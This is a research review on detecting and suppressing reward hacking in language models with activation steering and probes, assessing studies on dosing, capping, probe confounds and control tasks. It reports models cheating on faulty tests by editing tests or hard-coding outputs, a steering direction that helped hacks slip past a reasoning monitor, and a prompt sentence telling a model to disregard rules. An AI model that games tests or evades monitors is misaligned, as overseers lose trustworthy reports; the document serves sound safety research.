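If a model never hacks in samples, a developer can try to make it hack by adding a hacking direction to its activations. Suppose a model writes honest sorting functions in 10,000 rollouts, then returns the always-equal object in half of its rollouts once the developer adds the direction. This shows that the model can write the hack and that adding the direction at this strength is enough to make it do so. It doesn't show that the unsteered model was close to hacking. A prompt that described the loophole and asked for the hack might have had the same effect, and that would be weak evidence that the model would hack unasked.

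Removing a direction gives stronger evidence about natural behaviour. If a model already hacks, and removing the direction lowers its hack rate while removing random directions doesn't, then its hacks probably depended on something the direction represents. Beigi and colleagues' ablation, which cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points, is evidence of this kind. But this test can't be used when the hack rate is already zero, which is when a developer most wants a warning.

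A vector can also bring out behaviour that a model hardly showed before. In Sinii and colleagues' experiment, added vectors alone let a small model solve most of the maths problems it had failed, and it is hard to say whether they uncovered an existing ability or created a new one. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues cite a similar result from *Steering Language Model Goals with Value Transplant* (Jiang and Roger, 2026), in which shifting models' activations redirected them towards different goals. A model that pursues a new goal after such a shift may not have been inclined towards it beforehand.

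Steering a model towards bad behaviour is often easy, too. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found hallucination, deception and power-seeking among the behaviours that steering changed most. This suggests that models represent these behaviours distinctly, but not necessarily that they tend towards them.

### Could the smallest dose measure nearness?

How much steering it takes to make a model hack may be more informative than whether steering can make it hack at all. If one model starts hacking under weak steering and another only under strong steering, the first may have been closer to hacking before it was steered.

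Some theory supports this idea. In a simplified model of next-token prediction, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how the probability of each token z changes at steering strength α:

new probability of z ∝ p(z) × exp(α × M(z))

Here p(z) is the original probability, and M(z) measures how strongly the token is associated with the concept. Suppose a token that begins a hack is a million times less likely than its honest alternative, but its M is higher by 2. The two become equally likely when the steering strength α is ln(1,000,000)/2, or about 6.9. In this theory, strong enough steering makes any favoured token likely, however rare it was, so only the strength required can indicate how likely the token was originally.

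Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found a similar rule in real models. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, and steered it towards the answers of particular personas, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Within a limited range of doses, the log-odds of the persona's answer rose roughly in a straight line. With no examples in the prompt, their formula reduces to:

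log(p/(1 − p)) = b + a × m

Here m is the dose, b is the log-odds without steering, and a is how strongly the model responds. The behaviour becomes more likely than not at a dose of −b/a.

That dose depends on a as well as b, so it can rank two models wrongly. Suppose model A hacks once in 10,000 rollouts (b ≈ −9.2) and has a = 4, while model B hacks once in a million (b ≈ −13.8) and has a = 8. Model B reaches a hack rate of one half at a smaller dose than model A, about 1.7 compared with 2.3, even though it hacks 100 times less often without steering.

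The response to steering can differ for technical reasons, such as a noisier direction or a different layer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* reports that ten examples are enough to find a usable direction, but that directions built from 100 or more can be applied at stronger doses before the output becomes incoherent. Two developers could therefore measure different maximum doses for the same model just because they collected different amounts of data.

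A developer could instead measure the hack rate at two doses, fit the line, and extend it back to zero. For model A, the formula gives hack rates of about 3.9% at a dose of 1.5 and 23% at a dose of 2. With 200 rollouts at each dose, sampling error alone would leave the estimate of the natural rate uncertain by a factor of about 20 either way, from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. If the developer instead ran all 400 rollouts without steering and saw no hacks, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 130. Extending the line therefore lowers the upper bound only modestly, from about 1 in 130 to 1 in 500, and only if the line stays straight down to zero.

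In the task badness results, equal steering doses changed the log-odds of cheating by nearly equal amounts on one task but not on the other. On the task where Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs, the log-odds fell by 1.9, 2.0 and 1.8 with successive doses. On the second task, they rose by 1.5 with the first dose and 0.8 with the next. Extending a straight line back through the log-odds at those two doses would put the unsteered cheating rate at 57%, but it was 41%. A similar departure from a straight line would cause a much larger relative error in an estimate of a rate near 1 in 10,000.

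Even if hacking rises in a straight line with steering strength, the experiment needs controls. A large push in a random direction may also make a model hack by disturbing it, so the hacking direction has to work at strengths where random vectors of the same length don't. The hacking direction might also work by weakening the model's general reluctance to misbehave. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites a finding that a steering vector's cosine similarity to a model's refusal direction predicts how much the vector degrades the model's safety. Developers can check for this overlap, although removing the refusal direction from the vector doesn't fully restore safety.

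Steering must also leave the model competent, since a model that gets worse at honest coding may hack because nothing else works. Subtracting a direction can do damage too, and the damage can begin before the output looks strange. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted the task badness direction at 25% of an activation's typical length, 99% of Qwen's replies to a failed test in honest runs pointed out that the tests contradicted each other. At 37.5%, only 54% did.

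### Correcting for the push

Importance sampling can estimate the unsteered model's hack rate more directly, by drawing rollouts from the steered model and weighting each one by the ratio of its unsteered to steered probability. Suppose two models each hack in half of their steered rollouts. If the ratio averages 1/1,000 for the first model's hacks and 1/1,000,000 for the second's, their estimated natural hack rates are 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 2 million. The steering dose is used only to get samples, so it doesn't need to have the same effect in both models.

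Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. To keep the steered model close to the original, they mixed the two models' next-token probabilities, or let the steered model write the opening of a response and the original write the rest. They chose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point to make the estimates as stable as possible.

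They tested it on harmful answers, sycophancy and hallucination, all in much shorter text than a coding agent produces. Ratios multiply across tokens, so small differences compound. If the logarithm of the ratio varied independently by 0.05 per token, the ratios for rollouts of 80,000 tokens would typically vary by a factor of more than a million, and a few rollouts would dominate the estimate.

Induced hacks may also differ in kind from natural ones. Three researchers gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B programming problems with wrong tests and had Claude Sonnet 4 monitor its reasoning for signs of hacking. When the prompt encouraged hard-coded answers, the model hacked 23.1% of the time and the monitor caught 93.7% of the hacks. When the prompt told it to trace the logic carefully, it hacked 3.7% of the time and the monitor caught 41.7% of the hacks. A tester who induces hacking with a blunt prompt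 will mostly see the hacks that are easiest to catch.

The same researchers built a direction from the difference between hacks with innocent-looking reasoning and hacks with open reasoning. Adding it made the monitor miss a larger share of hacks in nearly every setting they tried. The result is fragile because the unsteered model hacked in only 2.5% of cases. If they ran each of the 164 problems once, that is four hacks, and the monitor caught three of them. They report no comparison with random directions and did not steer towards open reasoning.

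Steered hacks sometimes resemble natural ones. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues added or subtracted task badness at the 25% dose, Qwen still cheated by editing the test and saying that it contained a typo.

### Steering against hacking in long rollouts

In October 2026, Meek and colleagues tested whether they could lower the hack rate of an agent that was already hacking. Their 103 rollouts of Qwen3.5-27B ran for up to 120 turns and reached about 80,000 tokens each. They built a hacking direction from 24 of the 42 hacked rollouts and used another eight to choose the layer and other settings.

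The test set had 30 programming tasks with faulty tests, and the model attempted each one twice. It had hacked ten of these tasks before. The researchers steered only while the model was reasoning. To check its competence, they also gave it the original, solvable versions of the tasks.

They compared capping with plain subtraction, which shifts every token. The table shows some of their settings:

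| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted an honest attempt | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Subtract 2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Subtract 8 | 0% | 77% | 70% |
| Add an optimised vector, strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Written rules against hacking | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Both methods nearly eliminated hacking without a clear loss of ability. With 60 attempts per condition, zero hacks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and the differences in solve rate could easily be due to chance. Capping changes the activations less, which Meek and colleagues see as its advantage, but it did not clearly do better than subtraction on hacking or solve rate.

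The researchers trained the optimised vector instead of computing it from averages. They took 108 sentences in which the model committed to a hack, paired each with replacements such as "I should not cheat here," and adjusted the vector until adding it made the hacking sentences less likely and the replacements more likely. This vector had the best results in the table, but its success is weak evidence of how the model normally decides to hack, because the training could have produced any vector that changed the outcome.

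Written rules in the prompt worked about as well as steering, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers added a sentence telling the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that it should disregard any rule that got in the way. They did not try the same sentence on the steered models, so the experiment doesn't show that steering is harder to undo.

The unsteered model was already hacking, so these results are better evidence about natural behaviour than results from adding a direction to an honest model. The main gap is that Meek and colleagues did not test random directions. Some of the reduction could therefore have come from disturbing the model's reasoning, although the steady solve rate makes serious damage unlikely.

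### Did the model reject the hack or just finish sooner?

To measure how much their hacking direction also represents finishing the task, Meek and colleagues built a separate direction for approaching the next action. They compared tokens 20 to 60 places before the end of a stretch of reasoning with tokens more than 200 places before the end. They left out stretches that contained hacking or declining, and matched the two groups of tokens on how much reasoning came before them.

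The finishing direction had a cosine similarity of −0.24 with the hacking direction, so steering away from hacking also pushed the model somewhat towards finishing. An agent that submits its honest attempt early has less time to find a hack, so its hack rate could fall even if it were just as willing to cheat. Meek and colleagues calculated the part of the hacking direction that is unrelated to finishing, but did not steer with that part alone. Doing so would be a good test of this explanation.

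A similar problem came up in a defence against tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in the tools an agent uses. *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* found that steering made Qwen3-8B more resistant, but often by making the attack less noticeable to the model or by breaking repetitive loops in its reasoning, rather than simply by making it refuse more often.

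*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, shows why it matters to check honest work as well as hacking. The thesis subtracted a cheating direction from a coding model on 103 tasks from ImpossibleBench, the same family of tasks with faulty tests:

| When the direction was subtracted | Cheating rate | Legitimate solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.8% | 23.3% |
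| While the model read the prompt | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| While it read the prompt and wrote its answer | 1.0% | 13.5% |

Steering only during the prompt halved cheating, but it nearly halved honest success too. General damage to the model would produce a similar pattern. Steering throughout looks more specific, because cheating fell by 87% and honest success by 42%. But the unsteered model cheated on only about eight tasks, so a few chance outcomes could change the comparison.

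On the tasks where the model was most prone to cheat, steering only during the prompt eliminated cheating, while steering during both the prompt and the answer left it at 6.3%. The thesis concludes that the model mostly commits to cheating while reading the prompt. If so, reading the model's internals before it starts answering could help predict cheating. But steering only during the prompt also lowered the solve rate, which weakens the thesis's conclusion, since a model that has misunderstood the task may neither solve it nor find a way to cheat.

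*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* gives better evidence that the prompt matters. Steering on the prompt gave better combinations of hack rate and accuracy than steering on the response. The paper also adds a penalty during reinforcement learning that keeps the model's token predictions on the prompt close to those of the original model but leaves its responses free to change. With this penalty, hack rates stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%, and accuracy was as good or better. This suggests that learning to hack involves a change in how a model represents its task, which a developer might be able to track across checkpoints.

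How well subtraction works also depends on the model. Wilhelm and Kao subtracted a hacking direction from fine-tuned Qwen models playing their text game. The score the models earned through exploits without completing the task fell by 0.8 when 5% of the fine-tuning examples showed hacking, by 2.0 when 10% did, and by 2.2 when half did. These are selected results, and Wilhelm and Kao say the effect was not universal.

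### Short spikes before a hack

Meek and colleagues also looked at how the score along their hacking direction changed just before a hack. The score was volatile, so they compared its average with its maximum over the last stretch of reasoning before each tool call. The maximum was consistently better at predicting whether the next call would write a hack into the code, even after they controlled for turn number, amount of earlier reasoning and number of earlier submissions.

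They suggest that short spikes precede a hack more than a sustained rise does. This is compatible with the rise in task badness over several turns, because failures can build up slowly while a decision to cheat takes only a sentence or two.

The warning may come very late. The detailed comparison covers the last 128 reasoning tokens before a tool call, by which time the model may already be describing the hack. Meek and colleagues did not compare the spikes with a monitor that reads the same reasoning. An alarm at that point could still stop the edit, but it couldn't warn a developer days earlier that the model was likely to hack.

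The spikes were the reason for trying capping, which cuts off the peaks and leaves the other scores unchanged. Even the cap at 0, the lightest tested, reduced hacking from 27% to 10%, which fits the idea that the peaks matter. But subtraction, which lowers every score, worked about as well, so we can't tell from the steering results whether the peaks or the general level caused the hacks.

### From code to ordinary language

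Meek and colleagues used 309 prompts to test whether the direction worked outside coding. Each prompt asked for a piece of writing and stated an easily gamed measure of its quality. A model could hack such a prompt by, for example, stuffing its answer with keywords. An AI judge decided whether each answer was a hack and whether it was degenerate, meaning empty, cut off or stuck in a loop.

| Intervention | Hacked | Honest and complete | Degenerate |
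|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 4% |
| Subtract the coding direction, strength 24 | 28% | 72% | 1% |
| Add the optimised coding vector, strength 20 | 23% | 67% | 11% |
| Add a vector optimised with new replacement sentences, strength 28 | 6% | 83% | 11% |

The coding direction transferred, but less strongly. The last vector still came from the coding rollouts, though its replacement sentences only rejected cheating and no longer mentioned submitting a solution. It reduced hacking the most, but it also produced more broken answers.

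These results also suggest that dose is an unreliable measure of nearness. In coding, subtracting 2 units of the direction from Qwen's activations cut hacking by about nine-tenths. In ordinary writing, subtracting 24 units of the same direction cut it by a third. Qwen's activations have a different distribution in ordinary writing, which is why the researchers had to choose new settings. The larger dose therefore doesn't mean that Qwen's tendency to hack is twelve times stronger there.

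Meek and colleagues steered towards hacking only in fiction. They asked the model for short stories in which a character has something to lose by answering a question honestly, such as whether a stereo broke before or after its owner posted it. Averaged over six stories, the character lied 33% of the time without steering, 56% with the strongest steering towards hacking and 27% with the strongest steering away from it. But the effect varied between stories, and in one about an exaggerated CV, the strongest steering away from hacking raised lying from 70% to 90%.

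The words that the direction promotes fit this result. A tool for translating directions into vocabulary gave "disguised", "trick" and "cunning" at the hacking end, and Chinese words for "confirm" and "correct" at the other. The direction seems to represent a general idea of deception. But a character in a story tells the lies, and a model can write a more deceitful character without becoming more likely to cheat on its own tests.

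## Do the directions track a disposition or a topic?

Words such as "disguised" and "trick" fit a model that is about to cheat, but they also fit one that is explaining why it won't. A high score on a hacking direction can have several causes besides an inclination to hack:

- The text mentions tests, graders or cheating, as an honest review of someone else's tests would.
- The model is considering a hack that it will go on to reject. Meek and colleagues found such cases among the passages their judge had labelled as hacking, and removed them before training their optimised vector.
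- The probe has learned to recognise a particular fine-tuned model, and gives it high scores whatever it is doing.

A score can also correctly indicate a tendency to reward hack but look like a false positive, because a model with that tendency will behave normally on a task that has no loophole.

### Four cases

A model can mention hacking or not, and it can hack or not, which gives four cases:

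| | The model hacks | The model doesn't hack |
|---|---|---|
| Its text mentions hacking | It writes that it will hard-code the expected output, and does | It notices that it could hard-code the output, and reports the faulty test instead |
| Its text doesn't mention hacking | It returns an always-equal object and describes it as a correct solution | It sorts the list |

Honest refusals and silent hacks are the most informative cases, because a probe that responds to the topic gets both wrong. They match the refusal and the silent exploiter in the two-dimensional example.

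Suppose a detector only checks whether a rollout mentions hacking. If a share a of the hacks mention it, and a share b of the honest rollouts do, its AUROC is:

(1 + a − b)/2

In Jiang and colleagues' problems with read-only tests, 93% of the cheating solutions name the shortcut in a comment. If 2% of the honest solutions also named the shortcut, to say they weren't using it, a detector that responded only to such comments would have an AUROC of 0.955. Its AUROC would be 0.5 if half of the hacks and half of the honest solutions had these comments. It would be 0 if every honest solution had one and no hack did, because the detector would rank every honest solution above every hack. A detector that responded only to hacking would score 1 in all three cases.

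A sound evaluation therefore includes all four cases, and reports separately how well the probe ranks silent hacks above honest refusals.

Passing this test would show that a probe detects hacking and not just talk of hacking, but not that it detects a disposition to hack, which a model can have even while behaving well. To test for a disposition, researchers also have to vary whether a loophole exists. When the grader was honest, the model that Beigi and colleagues trained rarely hacked, but its question score stayed high. By the standard of the four cases, most of those high scores were false alarms, but the model started hacking again soon after the flawed tests returned.

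### Steering towards an automated grader

A direction may also change how much a model hacks without representing hacking. The experiment in *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* looks like an example. The researchers took the direction that separates prompts in which a script is the promised grader from those in which a human is, and added it to Qwen3.6-27B's activations at every token.

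Steering towards the script increased cheating in some tests. On a set of tasks with grading rules that were easy to game, steering towards the human grader made the model more willing to write a better answer that would score lower. In another test, on 100 coding tasks, the researchers had accidentally left each repository's later history, including the fix, where the model could find it. The model looked it up in 6 attempts when steered towards the human grader, 11 without steering and 15 when steered towards the script.

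In a game of chess against a far stronger engine, the model could cheat by replacing the game files. Steering towards the human grader made fair play much more likely. Steering towards the script increased the model's reasoning about cheating, but not how often it cheated. A probe that responded to such reasoning could have given a false alarm.

On ImpossibleBench, steering towards the human grader had the opposite effect and increased hacking. The model usually accompanied these hacks with long explanations that the user had asked for every test to pass and that hacking was the only way to do it. The researchers guess that the steered model expected a person to read the explanation, which would make the hack less harmful, and that increased sycophancy also contributed.

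The steering also affected behaviour unrelated to grading. Steering towards the script made the model more likely to choose murder in a simulated scenario and to seek power in a text adventure, but less likely to deceive or manipulate other characters.

### What the grading direction contains

The commenter who separated the type of grader from the grading criterion also compared the post's direction with several others:

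| Contrast used to build the other direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A program or a person archives the answer without judging it | 0.535 |
| Mechanical or warm style | 0.342 |
| Optimise the metric or pursue its purpose | 0.275 |
| Simulated benchmark or real work | 0.274 |
| Ruthless or ethical | 0.018 |
| Look for loopholes or avoid them | 0.005 |
| Mention grading or don't | 0.000 |

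Two random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√5,000, or ±0.014. The last three values are therefore about what we would expect from unrelated directions.

The researchers also built a separate direction for each grader by comparing prompts that mention it with prompts that don't mention grading. Those two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, possibly because both contain the idea that the answer will be graded. That idea cancels out in the original direction, so the original direction doesn't respond to just any mention of a grader, as such directions are usually suspected of doing, but this doesn't show that it tracks hacking.

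The commenter steered with the type of grader and the grading criterion separately, after removing the overlap between them, to find out which part of the direction affected behaviour. The first number in each table cell is for steering towards a human grader or a quality grade, and the second is for steering towards a machine grader or a correctness grade. The reward-hacking gap compares an answer's score under the stated grading rule with its general quality.

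| Direction, at strength 0.3 | Reward-hacking gap | Murder | Leaking secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 / 32 | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% |
| Machine or human only | 8 / 30 | 32% / 74% | 82% / 90% |
| Correctness or quality only | 11 / 16 | 22% / 92% | 38% / 92% |
| Random | 17 / 14 | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% |

The type of grader accounts for nearly all of the change in the reward-hacking gap. The criterion has much less effect, and the random direction has hardly any. The results for murder and leaking are harder to interpret because the random direction also changed both rates a lot. The commenter described the tests as rushed, so even the reward-hacking result needs to be replicated.

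The researchers favour one of several explanations for these effects, which is that training on automatically graded tasks gave the model a more ruthless persona that appears in similar settings. This would explain why steering affects murder and power-seeking as well as cheating.

Steering might instead give the model evidence about what the grader will reward. That would explain why the model games the grading rule more when it expects a script to grade it, since a script can't reject an answer for gaming the rule. But it doesn't explain why the model would expect a script to reward murder.

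Another commenter suggested that an automated grader implies that nothing real is at stake, so the model treats the scenario as a game. Some of the model's reasoning fits this. When steered towards the script, it shot a vampire in the text adventure, reasoning that shooting is often the safest choice in such games. The commenter proposed telling the model that a script will grade its answer but that the answer will affect real people. If the misbehaviour then disappeared, that would support the game explanation.

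None of these explanations easily accounts for the extra hacking on ImpossibleBench when the researchers steer the model towards the human grader. They have also tested only one fairly small model this way.

All three explanations raise the same problem for early warning. A model that expects a script to grade it would score high on this direction whether or not it tends to hack, because the score describes the situation and not the model's disposition, which is how it responds to that situation. To compare two models, a developer would have to give both the same prompts and measure how much each model's behaviour changes with the grader.

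### High scores without exploits

The full results for the five Qwen models that Wilhelm and Kao tested in their text game show how poorly the average hacking score matched the use of exploits:

| Share of fine-tuning examples that show hacking | Average hacking score | Share of steps that are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
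| 100% | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.2, where 1 would mean the same ranking of the models. The model with the lowest score used exploits about 16 times as often as the control.

The other model families show the same mismatch between score and exploit rate. The Llama model trained only on hacking examples had an average score of 0.751 and its control had 0.005, but neither used any exploits. The equivalent Falcon model averaged 0.999 and used no exploits, while its control averaged 0.075 and used exploits in 4.3% of its steps.

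Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as an internal state that leads to an exploit only in the right circumstances. That is plausible in general, but it doesn't fully explain the difference between the last two Qwen models, which played the same game with the same exploits available. A simpler explanation may be that the researchers trained the probe to tell the fully hacking model from the control, so the fully hacking model should score highest even if it never used an exploit.

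The researchers also tried predicting the next action from more than the hacking score. They added the model's uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one token and high when it spreads probability over many. The researchers also added context, such as the step number, the type of the previous action and the amount of reasoning allowed.

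For bad actions of any kind, including invalid and counterproductive moves, AUROC rose from 0.565 with the hacking score alone to 0.667 with everything included. For exploits, the hacking score alone had the highest AUROC, 0.769 compared with 0.756. But adding uncertainty raised a measure that gives more weight to how many flags are correct, from 0.134 to 0.156, where guessing would give 0.025. So uncertainty and context mainly helped predict bad actions in general, while the hacking score contributed most to predicting exploits.

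Results from a single fine-tuned model are more convincing, because the probe can't succeed by telling models apart. In the Qwen model trained on an even mix, the hacking score predicted exploits with an AUROC of 0.834 under one limit on reasoning. That figure is based on 39 exploits and is the best of several combinations of features and reasoning limits, so it is probably too high. Still, it suggests that the score contains some information about the next action.

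### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

A probe can detect a fine-tuned model even on text unrelated to its fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of random web text. The average difference in activations revealed what the models had learned.

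For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the difference translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added it to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks. An AI agent with access to such differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

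The simplest version of the problem is easy to write down. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector b to every activation h. A probe with weights w then gives the fine-tuned model a score of:

(h + b) · w = h · w + b · w

The term b · w is the same for every text. If it is large, a probe trained to separate a hacking model from a control can do so almost perfectly, and it will still flag the hacking model when that model writes something unrelated, such as a recipe.

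A researcher can measure this shift by scoring ordinary web text with both models. If the two models score about the same on coding tasks after the shift is subtracted, the probe was mostly telling the two models apart. We would expect such a probe to produce results like Wilhelm and Kao's for Llama, where the scores differed greatly but the exploits did not differ at all.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to training examples that all share a theme. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of them, though the model sometimes learned the intended content less well. Anyone testing an early-warning probe on models fine-tuned to have different tendencies would need to mix in unrelated text too.

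### When vampires work just as well

One researcher ran into a similar problem with gradient routing, a method that confines what a model learns from suspected hacks to one part of its weights, which developers then delete. To pick out the suspected hacks, the researcher built a direction from about 20 pairs of cheating and clean solutions and used it to sort Qwen3-4B's rollouts in the same environment Wong and colleagues used.

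Routing with the hacking direction cut the hack rate from 32.3% to zero, but so did routing with a direction for vampires versus werewolves. A random direction cut it to 9.4%.

This happened because the researcher, to save time, had added four ready-made hacks to every batch early in training, while the model wrote all the other rollouts. Any direction that separated ready-made text from the model's own text would also separate these hacks from the other rollouts. Adding the same number of ready-made honest solutions would have removed most of this confound.

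The researcher then tested the directions on rollouts that all came from the model. The measure, F0.5, is similar to F1 but gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

In the residual stream, the direction from hand-written pairs scored 0.37, the direction from model-written pairs 0.33, and the vampire direction 0.26. A direction fitted to the true labels scored 0.69. No direction built without labels reached 0.5, even when the researcher took it from other parts of the network. The researcher concluded that steering vectors classify hacks too poorly for this use.

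Part of the reason may be that hacks were rare. If 5% of rollouts were hacks, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest ones would have an F0.5 of 0.37, even though its AUROC would be at least 0.9. So the result is compatible with Wu and Tang's AUROC of 0.97 for their shortcut direction on a very similar loophole. The 0.26 is more worrying, because it means a direction with no connection to hacking did almost as well as the hand-written pairs.

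The researcher also used such pairs to set the starting weights of two adapters, one meant to absorb the hacks. Deleting that adapter after training cut hacking from 52.9% to 19.5%. When the researcher swapped the roles of the two adapters, hacking still fell to about 22%, though the model also solved fewer problems. Much of the reduction may therefore have come from deleting an adapter rather than from what the direction represents.

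### Control tasks

Researchers who study grammar in language models have long worried that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing about grammar can help with this task, so success should reflect the probe's own capacity to memorise. They defined selectivity as:

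selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A hacking probe that is right 95% of the time on real labels and 55% of the time on random ones has a selectivity of 0.40. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is one argument for keeping probes simple.

High selectivity rules out memorisation, but it doesn't show that a probe detects reward hacking rather than a related topic. A model's activations also encode whether a text mentions tests. If mentions and hacks usually occur together, a probe that detects mentions will have high selectivity too. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question, which is too strong a conclusion for reward hacking.

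A newer variant is more useful because it targets a specific clue, the state's position in the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model reach the right answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used information beyond position.

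A test of hacking probes could use the programming problem in place of the position, shuffling the labels among attempts at the same problem. This keeps each problem's share of hacks the same, so a probe that only recognises easily hacked problems would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

Results from a control that gives each problem one random label are harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels for words, less than 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation was that activations identify the word, so a method that reads activations well can also find the word's random label. Activations probably identify programming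 problems too, so a high score on this control would show that a probe could rely on recognizing the problem, but not that it does.

### The same problem without the telltale words

Comparing hacks only with honest attempts at the same problem avoids much of this difficulty, but a detector can still use other differences between them. In the problems with read-only tests, most cheating attempts passed the visible tests and most honest ones failed. Jiang and colleagues found that whether an attempt passed was enough on its own to give an AUROC of 0.742. Their activation detector still reached 0.993 when they compared only attempts that passed, so it wasn't relying only on that difference. However, seven simple features of the code reached 0.983. Where the model could edit the tests, the activation detector fell to 0.906, although only 17 problems had both honest and cheating attempts that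 passed.

They also came close to running the four-case test. They took 3,463 passing solutions that models had written during or after reinforcement learning, and looked separately at those without words such as "hardcode", "expected", "example" or "cheat". Their totals imply this breakdown:

| | Cheating | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Contains such a word | 730 | 601 |
| Contains none | 233 | 1,899 |

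Checking solutions for words such as "example" would give an AUROC of about 0.76. The activation detector reached 0.989 on all the solutions and 0.980 on those without such words, so it evidently doesn't depend on them. The most informative comparison is missing. It would test the detector on the 233 cheats without these words and the 601 honest solutions with them. Even that test would be easier than it should be, because an honest solution that contains the word "example" is rarely a refusal to cheat.

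Jiang and colleagues also tested the activation detector on hacks without telltale comments. They trained a model with a penalty from a detector that used only word frequencies. The model learned to cheat without the comments, and by step 240 the word detector's AUROC had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. The word detector gave low scores to 339 of the 344 cheating solutions from the later part of training. The activation detector, which was not used in that training, flagged 96% of those solutions.

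This is good evidence that the activation detector responds to more than vocabulary. It doesn't show that the activations contain information beyond what is in the code, because a program that searched for values copied from the visible tests reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the same solutions. All of these hacks were also complete or in progress. A detector that recognises hard-coding, whatever words surround it, may still be uninformative about a model that has never hard-coded an answer.

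### New exploits and borrowed text

If a direction represents a general inclination to exploit graders, it should also work on exploits that its builders didn't use. Jiang and colleagues trained five versions of their detector on problems where nearly all the cheating involved tampering with tests, then tried them on hard-coded answers and code that treats the visible inputs specially. All five had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the familiar kind of cheating. On the new kind they differed widely:

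| How the detector combines token scores | Trained on test tampering only | Trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight highest | 0.959 | 0.997 |
| Average of all | 0.785 | 0.997 |
| Highest average over 32 neighbouring tokens | 0.770 | 0.997 |
| Attention | 0.671 | 0.997 |
| Last token | 0.592 | 0.995 |

The attention version did best on the familiar kind of cheating, at 0.990, so a developer who tested only on that kind would have had no reason to avoid it. Jiang and colleagues had already used their training problems to choose the version that transferred best, so its 0.959 isn't just the luckiest of five results. But one successful transfer between two kinds of cheating is weak evidence that the detector tracks a general inclination to cheat. It may have learned something the two kinds have in common, such as test values written out in the code.

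Jiang and colleagues also cite Kirch and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, as a reason to doubt that probes trained on another model's text will keep working. "Off-policy" text is text that didn't come from the model under study. The vampire result shows one way such probes can fail, since a probe may learn who wrote the text.

The obvious way to keep the directions from tracking a topic is to train them on the model's own behaviour, but until the model first hacks, a developer has to use borrowed or invented text. The best available protection is to take the honest examples from the same source as the hacks and check that unrelated directions built in the same way do clearly worse.

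No published direction appears to have passed all of these checks. The table shows the results that bear on each one most directly.

| Check | Results that pass | Results that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Uses honest passages about hacking as negatives | Meek and colleagues, who contrast hacking with declining to hack | Wilhelm and Kao, whose negatives come from a control model |
| Detects hacks without telltale words | Jiang and colleagues, AUROC 0.980 | The word-frequency detector, which fell to 0.14 |
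| Separates attempts at the same problem | Jiang and colleagues, 0.987 | None of the other directions here has a published result |
| Beats unrelated directions | Wu and Tang, 0.97 against at most 0.57; Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, steering Qwen | Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, steering GPT-OSS; the first gradient-routing test |
| Works on a new kind of exploit | Beigi and colleagues, 0.81 to 0.86; Jiang and colleagues, 0.959 with the eight highest scores | Jiang and colleagues, 0.592 with the last token |
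| Ranks models by how often they hack | None for reward hacking alone | Wilhelm and Kao, rank correlation 0.2 in Qwen |
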